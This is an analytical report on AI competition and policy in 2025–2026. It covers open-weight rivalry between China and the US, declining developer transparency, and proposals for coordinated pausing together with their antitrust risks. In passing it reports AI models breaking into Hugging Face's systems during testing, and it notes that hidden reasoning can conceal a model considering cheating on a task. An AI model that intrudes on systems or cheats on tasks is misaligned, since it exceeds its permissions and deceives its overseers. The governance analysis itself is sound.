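China's talks about limiting access to its advanced models look like a response to American controls on closed models. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, and the US government then became involved in deciding who could use the strongest American models. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that the Chinese government wanted similar power over Chinese models. The order of events fits, but the explanation is an outside firm's interpretation of the government's motives. The talks started in June, so they can't have been a response to an American ban on Chinese models that was proposed in July.

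The United States' response to K3 is better documented, since officials named Moonshot when they threatened sanctions. They responded to Chinese openness by considering restrictions on Chinese models and promoting American ones, but only the promotion has become policy. On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the US and Chinese governments had both signalled they would rein in open weights. By the end of October, both had instead left models that were already public unrestricted, and neither could have recalled them.

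The American framework places no requirements on companies that publish weights, while the Chinese draft would let the government require a licence. Both governments can still use trade lists against the other country's companies. Both also have an incentive to wait, because American businesses would lose cheap software if the United States blocked Chinese models, and other countries would have a reason to choose American open models if China stopped exporting its own.

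### Do open models win influence or arm an adversary?

Supporters of openness expect a country to gain influence when others build on its models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, sees an opportunity for China to make the world dependent on its technology while cheap American alternatives are scarce. Brookings compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices in the United States while Chinese manufacturers quickly won markets elsewhere.

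There is good evidence that people use Chinese open models widely, including in the United States. Stanford HAI calls them unavoidable in the global market. Evidence of political influence is much weaker. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers needs nothing more from the developer, and can replace the model when a better one appears. It is more likely to become dependent by expecting the next free release or by buying related cloud services. Even that dependence may be limited, because Lambert finds that users favour comparable Western models.

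The opposing argument is that published weights help an enemy. ChatBIT is only weak evidence for this, and the case for keeping American models from China's army has weakened further since 2024. Chinese developers now publish better open models than almost any Western company does, so the army can get them at home. Publishing an American model clearly stronger than China's best would help the army much more, but the large American companies have kept such models closed.

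Americans now worry more about what criminals might do with Chinese weights. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues for restrictions because K3 is cheap and good at coding but lacks guardrails. The government tests suggest that K3 isn't an exceptional hacking tool, and defenders such as Hugging Face use Chinese open models too. An expert told CFR that an open model as good at hacking as Mythos would be more dangerous. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes requiring every model to pass the same safety tests before entering the American market. This would be fairer than a ban, but criminals could still download models that failed.

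A model like that would threaten China as well. Webster doubts that Beijing would restrict open models out of fear of dissidents, whom it can already monitor closely, but thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could persuade it to. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that China might, like the United States, judge such models too dangerous to release. China may have to decide soon. If Amodei's estimate of a six- to twelve-month gap was right, a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview, which was announced in April 2026, would arrive between October 2026 and April 2027.

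## Has competition made developers disclose less about their models?

Mozilla found that developers of open-weight models rarely publish the recipe for their training data along with the weights. A company can even become more open about its weights while becoming less open about its methods. In 2019, OpenAI described how it built GPT-2 but held back the full model. In 2025, it released the weights of its gpt-oss models but, in Dylan Patel's view, revealed few of its technical secrets.

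There is good evidence that rivalry has made developers more secretive about their methods. The evidence on safety results is mixed, because some companies now publish far more of them than in 2023.

### What OpenAI left out about GPT-4

OpenAI was unusually frank that competition was one reason it withheld details about GPT-4, which it launched in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as its reasons for leaving out the model's size, the hardware and computing power used in training, the construction of the dataset and the training method. The report did include the model's exam results, including a top-10% score on a simulated bar exam, and a long system card about its risks.

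OpenAI carefully omitted how much computing power it used to train GPT-4. It reported that it had predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with at most a thousandth as much, but its graphs set GPT-4's computing power at 1, so readers could see the trend without learning the amount.

In *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’* (Kahn, 2023), OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, then said the company was secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and it didn't want rivals to copy its achievement quickly. He expected safety to become an important reason later, once models could easily do serious harm. This is strong evidence that competition made OpenAI more secretive, because a senior insider said so at the time, although he didn't name a particular rival.

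### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the company wanted to protect its edge in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) relays that some papers now had to wait six months and that researchers needed several approvals before publishing.

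An embargo can make sense for a company that still wants credit for its research. In a made-up example, publishing a method brings a company 2 units of benefit by attracting researchers, but the company loses 5 if rivals can use the method immediately. If waiting six months reduces that loss to 1, the company gains overall by publishing then. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, so some competitors may have caught up before a six-month embargo ends.

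DeepMind also held back research that showed Google's models performing worse, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to the scientists' accounts in Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Protecting a trade secret explains neither decision. Google had an obvious interest in hiding its own models' poor results, but simple rivalry would have given it a reason to publish OpenAI's weaknesses. Perhaps its managers feared that OpenAI would respond in kind, though nothing in the reporting confirms this.

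Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, called the new rules the end of an era of openness. She doubted that DeepMind would still release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, as readily. That may be too pessimistic, because the embargo reportedly covered only certain papers, and a biology tool is little help to a company building a rival chatbot. Her company makes AI tools for science, so it benefits when others publish.

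In November 2026 DeepMind employees were in dispute with the company over contract clauses that ban criticism for life. Google said it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new staff, but researchers wanted it to change the old ones too, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that frustration was growing at DeepMind's London labs. The clauses could affect what outsiders learn about competition, because much of the evidence about rushed launches at Google and OpenAI came from current and former staff, though nothing links the clauses themselves to a competitor.

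### Why companies hide a model's reasoning

A developer can show users a reasoning model's full chain of thought, a summary of it, or only the final answer. Before gpt-oss, OpenAI hid the full chain of thought because competitors could train on it.

Suppose a rival sends a developer's model 100,000 mathematics problems. If each answer is 10 tokens long, the rival gets 1 million tokens of training material. If the developer also shows 2,000 tokens of working for each problem, the rival gets 201 million. The working is also better training material than the answers alone, because it shows how to break a problem into steps and recover from a mistake.

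Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't stop distillation completely. A rival can have its own model try each problem many times, keep the attempts that reach the answer it copied from the original model, and train on those. This takes more computing power, so hiding the reasoning mainly makes copying slower and more expensive.

Showing only a summary of the model's reasoning also makes the model harder for honest users to check. They may not notice that it misread a question or considered cheating on a task. The developer can still read the full text, so only it gets the safety benefit of such checks.

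### Gemini 2.5 Pro and other late safety documents

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, another name for a system card. On 2 April, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a safety report was "forthcoming". A week later Google still hadn't published one, as Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found. Critics said Google had broken promises from three earlier agreements:

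- At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the best existing models. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and attempts to make the model misbehave.
- Under a G7 code of conduct that October, it committed to report publicly what its advanced systems could do, where they fell short, and which uses were appropriate.
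- In Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be open about how it carried out safety evaluations and to explain the role of governments and other outsiders in them.

The Seoul promise exempts information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details out of proportion to the public benefit. That might justify leaving a detail out of the model card, but it hardly justifies publishing no card at all. People who start using a model at launch can't benefit from warnings published weeks later, though Google could argue that the passages Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline.

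Google also didn't answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had tested the model. In its statement, the company claimed to have done the tests. Doing them is much better than skipping them, but outsiders couldn't check the results.

Earlier that year, OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks late, and critics found Meta's safety report on Llama 4 short and lacking in detail. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute blamed growing pressure to be first. This is plausible, since a company can meet a launch date by postponing the documentation, but nobody inside Google has said on record that a rival's launch delayed its model card.

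Politics is another possible explanation. By then the Trump administration had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and Vice President JD Vance had said that policies for growth should come before safety. The penalty for breaking a voluntary promise to the previous administration had probably fallen for every company at once.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have scored AI companies' disclosures three times. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), covered ten developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar products. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, in three areas. Upstream indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, model indicators cover its properties, abilities and risks, and downstream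 indicators cover how people use it and what happens afterwards.

In 2023, the researchers gathered public information themselves. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), they asked developers to submit reports, and 14 did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, covers 13 companies, seven of which wrote their own reports. Two researchers score each indicator separately and settle any disagreements, and the company can then challenge the result.

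| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Average of all companies in that edition | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The French company Mistral's score fell the most between 2024 and 2025, from 55 to 18. IBM's rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in the index's history, and the business software company Writer's rose from 56 to 72.

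Most of the 17-point drop in the average comes from changes in which companies the researchers scored. The four newcomers in 2025 scored low: 14 each for xAI and the image company Midjourney, 26 for Alibaba and 32 for DeepSeek. Scores for the nine companies in both editions fell by only 5 or 6 points on average.

Even that smaller fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers rewrote the test. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were revised and only nine were unchanged. Some indicators also became stricter. A company could previously earn a point for almost any description of its model's abilities, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

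The way the researchers collected information also affects the scores. The 2024 reports disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company, which accounts for much of that year's rise. In 2025 only 30% of the companies approached agreed to write a report, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which may have lowered their scores. Companies that didn't write reports also seem to be more secretive in general. On six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a list of changes to the model, they averaged 3.5 points, compared with 4.6 for the others.

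Changes in what individual companies disclose are better evidence of a decline than the averages, because they don't depend on the scoring. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. The Israeli company AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report on Llama 2 but not on Llama 4.

The large companies' scores have also become more alike. The five in the table scored between 12 and 54 in 2023, but between 31 and 46 in 2025. All five belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that it coordinates what its members disclose. They suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. If so, competition discourages a company from being either much more open or much more secretive than its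 rivals.

Whether a developer releases its model weights is a poor guide to how much else it discloses. The five developers with open flagship models averaged 50 points for transparency in 2025, against 35 for the eight with closed ones. But IBM and AI21 Labs account for the difference. The other three open developers, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are the best known and averaged only 30.

### Rivalry, security or fear of lawsuits?

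Developers usually have more than one reason to withhold a piece of information. Some of the reasons in the table come from the companies or from Wan and colleagues, and others are inferences.

| Information withheld | Rivalry | Security | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | Rivals could gather the same data | Attackers could plant harmful material in it | Copyright holders could sue |
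| Computing power and design | Rivals could copy the approach | Attackers could reverse-engineer the model | Little |
| Results of risk tests | A bad result could lose customers | Attackers could learn what to try | Injured users could cite them |

Companies' own explanations often combine these motives. Google told the researchers that figures for computing power could give competitors an idea of its approach and could also help "bad actors" work out more about the model. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said that the information was proprietary and that it wanted to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. This is direct evidence that rivalry is a motive, though the wording is so general that it may also cover other reasons.

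Security explains less of developers' secrecy than companies sometimes imply. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their weights from theft, including Google and Anthropic, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. If they can describe their defences in general terms without helping thieves, they could probably describe more of their training in the same way.

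Fear of lawsuits is most plausible as a reason for secrecy about training data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, so publishing a list of sources could be very expensive. Companies earned an average of 15% of the available points for disclosing the properties of their data, such as its size and languages. But legal exposure can't explain why they also hide how much computing power they used. Rivalry fits that better, since developers disclose the least about computing power for the models that outsiders think used the most.

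IBM is an exception. It earned every upstream point and disclosed that its small Granite model had cost about $10 million. A company with a small model has fewer secrets that the leaders would want. IBM also sells to businesses and advertises its openness to customers who worry about pirated data or biased answers. Competing for those customers has made IBM more open, although the race to build the strongest model seems to make companies more secretive.

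Competition also affects which test results companies publish. Twelve of the 13 companies disclosed tests of what their models could do, which helps them sell the models. Only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at launch: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. None adequately disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the questions used to test the model. A large overlap would suggest that the model had memorised some of the answers, so a company could make its scores look worse than its rivals' if it were the only one to publish this figure.

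The motives would be easier to tell apart if something changed that affected only one of them. For example, if courts settled the copyright questions and companies still refused to list their data sources, rivalry would become the more likely explanation.

### Longer safety documents, same secrets

Developers have greatly expanded some disclosures since 2023. The GPT-4 report ran to 98 pages, including its system card. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview is more than twice as long, and the company now publishes risk reports as well. OpenAI published a safety overview the day it launched Astra, an improvement on 2025, when some safety documents came late. These publications let outsiders see decisions and failures that companies once kept private, including Anthropic's lapse with its biology filters.

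But the new openness is mostly about safety. Anthropic still left the technical details out of its card for Fable 5, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Companies seem more willing to publish information that rivals can't easily use.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found a similar imbalance in what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models. The public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common serious incidents and most kinds of misuse are. The leading organisations had made significant progress on sharing usage data but only moderate progress on reporting incidents.

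Laws may lead developers to disclose some of what competition has led them to withhold. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and because the rule covers every company that offers a model there, complying doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to a rival. Wan and colleagues expect the rule to raise scores in the next edition of the index.

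But Partnership on AI warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly call for companies to share information privately. In 2023, OpenAI similarly planned to give selected outsiders more technical details of GPT-4. A company can tell a regulator about a dangerous test result without helping its competitors, so it has much less commercial justification for withholding the result. Customers and independent researchers, though, can't check what the company said.

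## Could developers agree among themselves to hold releases to a common bar?

A developer that delays a model for extra safety work, or publishes more than its competitors do, puts itself at a disadvantage. If every leading developer promised to meet the same standard before a release, none would lose customers to the others by meeting it. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies spoke in favour of slowing down together. They do not appear to have agreed on a common release standard since then, and American competition law makes it risky for them to try.

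### What an agreement needs

Such an agreement needs a trigger, meaning an event that obliges a company to hold a model back, such as a test showing that the model can break into well-defended computers. It also needs a shared standard that the company must meet before releasing the model. The other members need a way to check that the company has met it, and a response if it cheats.

In the simple game between two developers, a guaranteed penalty of more than 1 unit for releasing early is enough to make both wait. If members would catch cheating only a quarter of the time, the penalty has to be more than 4 units. Members of a voluntary pact have few penalties that large. They can complain in public or drop their own restraint, but dropping it also removes the protection they joined the pact to get. A voluntary pact therefore depends heavily on being able to detect cheating reliably.

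A promise about releases is easier to verify than a promise about development, because anyone can see that a company has released a model, but the company can train a model or use it internally without any outward sign. Even with a release, only an insider can see whether the company first ran the tests it had promised. A promise about releases also would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during testing.

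### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed scheme is older than the current debate. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and on similar ones.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models of their own.
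4. The developer investigates the dangerous capability and puts safeguards in place.
5. Everyone resumes work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett's pact would make releases safer partly by making developers less open. A pause would cover training, deployment and the publication of related research, because that research could help another company build the same kind of model quickly. Developers would also restrict access to similar models they had already released, so Alaga and Schuett want members not to publish the weights of frontier models at all.

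A developer could report a failed test to the other members directly or announce it to the public. An auditor that tests several companies' models could also warn its other clients. Alaga and Schuett suggest checking compliance through whistleblower programmes, or by giving an outside body the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings. They also considered having developers scrutinise one another, but a survey of experts had found little support for that.

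A pause under this scheme starts with a test result, unlike a general moratorium. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking every AI developer to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused, as Felstead (2026) recalls in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

Alaga and Schuett did not settle how bad a test result has to be, or how alike two models must be to count as similar. These details matter because one company's failed test could stop everybody. Suppose five developers each test four models a year, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

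1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

With a 1% chance per test, it falls to 18%. Members could reduce false alarms by setting a very high threshold, but they would miss more dangerous models.

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ in what makes a developer pause.

| Version | Why a developer pauses | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The public puts pressure on it | It can ignore the pressure |
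| Joint agreement | It has promised the other developers | The promise may break competition law |
| Shared auditor | It has agreed to pause if any model the auditor tests fails | One bad test can stop several companies |
| Legal duty | The law requires tests and pauses | Legislators have to pass the law first |

OpenAI's delay of Astra resembles the voluntary version, but the coordinated step never happened, because Anthropic went on selling and releasing its own models.

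### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In a June essay about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a meaningful pause would need several well-funded companies, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and confirm that the others had stopped. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reported that Anthropic wanted developers, including itself, to prepare for such a slowdown.

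Anthropic's offer is notable because it came from a market leader and concerned its most profitable products. But Anthropic risked little by making it, because nobody yet had a way to verify a pause, and a company that planned to cheat could have made the same offer.

On 28 July, employees of several competing companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,171 signatures in one early count and 1,324 in a later one that Willison cites. The signatories included:

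- Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark of Anthropic;
- Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer;
- Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist;
- Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

The signatories wanted governments and companies to have the option to pause or delay releases. Fortune (2026) described this as having tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. They did not ask any company to use that option, though some headlines made the request sound stronger. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, went further in a personal comment and said he would like developers to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. He also thought the statement would help people see that others shared their concern, which could matter if companies are racing mainly because each expects the others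 to race. The day after the statement came out, Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls on all frontier developers to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately. Five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California issued it on 3 September, the day OpenAI launched Astra. They presented the framework as an addition to government action, which they expected to be too slow. The companies would negotiate it jointly, and outside organisations would be able to verify it. The legislators left the companies to choose the trigger, the standard and the penalties, which are the parts most likely to cause disagreement.

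*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established". He believed that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) explained why he had changed his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face incident also worried him, since a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could have done catastrophic damage. He stressed that development would continue, but at a pace that gave companies enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had done so.

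His plan has three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives an outside team, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team checks safety practices, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
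- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. This was the part of the plan most useful to a future pact, because rivals could believe a promise that an independent team could check from inside the company. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator could also tell competitors that a company had met a standard without revealing how its models work, which would remove one excuse for secrecy.

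The other chief executives replied the same day. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements and told his staff that OpenAI was considering slowing down. Demis Hassabis also responded favourably (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*). These replies are good evidence that the leaders of four competing companies liked the idea in principle, but they do little to show that a deal exists, because none of the four is on record as accepting a date, a threshold or a penalty.

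### What changed afterwards

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". On 29 September, however, he and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, says it creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive and thought the accord supported steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

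The accord is the closest thing to a joint commitment from these months, but the clearest changes since then have come from individual companies. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Outsiders have already learned something important from the arrangement, because METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That figure is close to the doubling that helps define a "highly capable" model in Anthropic's policy, though the two measures may not be the same.

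In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would require a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days as an experiment.

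Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, the company had recently paused general releases of new frontier models. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the training delay.

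Anthropic is willing to accept a wait of 60 to 90 days instead of 14 if a law imposes it on everyone, which gives a rough indication of how much competition matters to the company. The Straits Times attributes the shorter period to investors' demands and the need to keep up with rivals, which is plausible for a company that had gone public that month. Amodei described the 14 days as a small first step and said Anthropic might lengthen the period.

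Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the pledge hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of Claude followed once self-improvement took off, which he considers an optimistic assumption, fourteen days for each would total only 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is less dismissive and estimates how long each measure would delay two milestones.

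| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait throughout | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In Lifland's model, the six-week postponement of training would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. This estimate is very uncertain, and the model may slightly understate the effect of the postponement.

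Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days also applies only to using a new model for its own research into better AI. As worded, it would allow Anthropic to sell the model on the first day, so a common bar for releases would need a separate commitment.

### Why a joint delay might be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", which means that courts condemn them without considering their justification.

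A joint delay can look like a limit on output because competitors would be agreeing not to supply something their customers want. If three companies held back better models for six months, none would have to worry about losing customers to a better product, and all three could keep charging for the old ones. This is much the same result a cartel would want, even if the companies were acting entirely for safety.

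A safety motive may not protect such an agreement in court. Felstead points to a Supreme Court case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient towards AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and damages that the court can triple. If a two-month delay cost each of 10 million subscribers $5 a month in lost value, the loss would be $100 million and the companies could owe $300 million.

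The legal risk depends on which version of coordinated pausing the companies choose. If each company decides for itself to pause under public pressure, there is no agreement to prosecute. A formal pact is the riskiest. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still restrict what another could sell. The features that make a pact work, such as firm commitments, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

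In March 2026 Felstead recommended in Lawfare that policymakers create safe harbours, which protect specified kinds of cooperation from prosecution. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have since opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. Felstead wants any new guidelines to explain when courts should weigh the benefits of a joint pause instead of condemning it automatically. But guidelines would not bind state attorneys general or stop private lawsuits. A law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would remove most of the legal risk, since obeying the law isn't a conspiracy, but Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.

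Much useful cooperation doesn't involve a delay. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also discusses joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources. These don't restrict anyone's products, so they should be easier to defend than a pause, though he argues that fear of antitrust action may discourage even clearly beneficial cooperation.

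### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to make AI progress slower than it would have been under competition, which reduces the value of a subscription. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing publicly, and Fortune reports that most of the alleged coordination took place on 12 September.

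The court apparently had not ruled by early December. The public statements look like weak evidence for the subscribers, who need to prove an agreement. Praising a competitor's essay is different from promising to delay a product, and Altman had mainly welcomed federal requirements. Messages showing that the companies had privately discussed their release schedules would make the case much stronger. Even if the subscribers lose, how quickly they sued will probably make company lawyers more cautious about safety talks.

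The plaintiffs are not arguing that AI should develop without limits. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

### Do developers need an exemption?

Amodei had asked the government to arrange talks between developers or at least permit them. Officials would have to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety, but they would not have to take part. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin the work.

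In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and argue that the companies can hold properly structured safety talks in the meantime. Felstead is more sympathetic to joint pauses, but he also opposes a general exemption. A few companies already dominate the industry, and if they could discuss delays freely, they might also discuss prices, customers or which products to drop.

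Altman and the critics seem right about most safety work. Companies can exchange test methods, report incidents and admit evaluators without promising to withhold anything. But they can't safely promise to delay a release when a competitor's test fails, which is the central promise of a pact. A waiver covering only this promise, with a published trigger and an official present at the talks, would answer much of the objection. Amodei's suggestion that the government need not take part is harder to defend.

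### Could the leaders use a pact to shut out challengers?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that the proposal came from the company that was winning the race. A leader can benefit from a slowdown even if it is sincere about safety, because the slowdown may preserve its lead.

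*Anthropic Armageddon*, an article the Washington Examiner published before the September essay, accused Amodei of promoting rules that would protect established companies. It compared them to approval rules so expensive to meet that generic drugs never reach the market. If a common standard costs $20 million a year to meet, for example, a company with $10 billion in sales spends 0.2% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $40 million in sales spends 50%.

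Anthropic's side reasonably answers, in a reply The Code reproduced, that the company tries to support rules that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. California's law, for example, exempts companies below $500 million. Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would likewise restrain the very best models and leave other developers free to catch up.

That answers the charge only if the final agreement has such an exemption. But the exemption would let challengers close the gap while the leaders waited, giving the leaders more and more reason to abandon the pact. Basing the rule on a model's capabilities rather than its developer's size would help, because a challenger would have to meet the standard once its own model became equally dangerous. This would still be hard on companies that publish their weights, because under Alaga and Schuett's scheme they could not release a frontier model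 in that form at all.

### Would it hold without Chinese and open-weight developers?

A pact between American companies would leave out Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, several of which publish their best models. How long the pact could last depends mainly on whether its members delay releases or slow development.

Suppose the members are 4.4 months ahead, which is Mozilla's estimate of the lead that closed models have over open ones. They slow development to a fraction v of its normal speed, while everyone else continues at full speed. The outsiders catch up after

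4.4 / (1 − v) months

If the members stop completely, the outsiders catch up in 4.4 months. If the members work at half speed, it takes 8.8 months, and at 80% of normal speed it takes 22. In each case the members have lost 4.4 months of progress by then, so a milder slowdown makes the pact last longer without increasing the total delay it can achieve.

This is a serious problem for Amodei's plan. He hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research without giving up the American lead, which he put at six to twelve months in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. He can have both only if Chinese developers also slow down, whether by agreement or because they lack chips. They might also slow down if they have been learning from American models and no new ones appear. Lifland thinks safety will take many years of slower progress and that an international deal is therefore probably necessary.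 Anthropic's June offer also assumed that companies in several countries would take part. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but this is much less than a joint slowdown.

A release standard sets developers back much less. If every member delays each model by four weeks but keeps developing the next one, the delays don't accumulate, so a 4.4-month lead shrinks only once, to about three and a half months. American companies could probably sustain that without China's participation, since OpenAI accepted a similar delay for Astra with no promise from anyone.

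Developers would find it harder to hold releases to a common bar if an outsider published a model that fell below it. Members would be holding back products while customers downloaded a comparable model for free, and the public would already be exposed to the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. An agreement that bound its members only while every competitor was careful, like Anthropic's commitment to match its rivals, could collapse after one such release.

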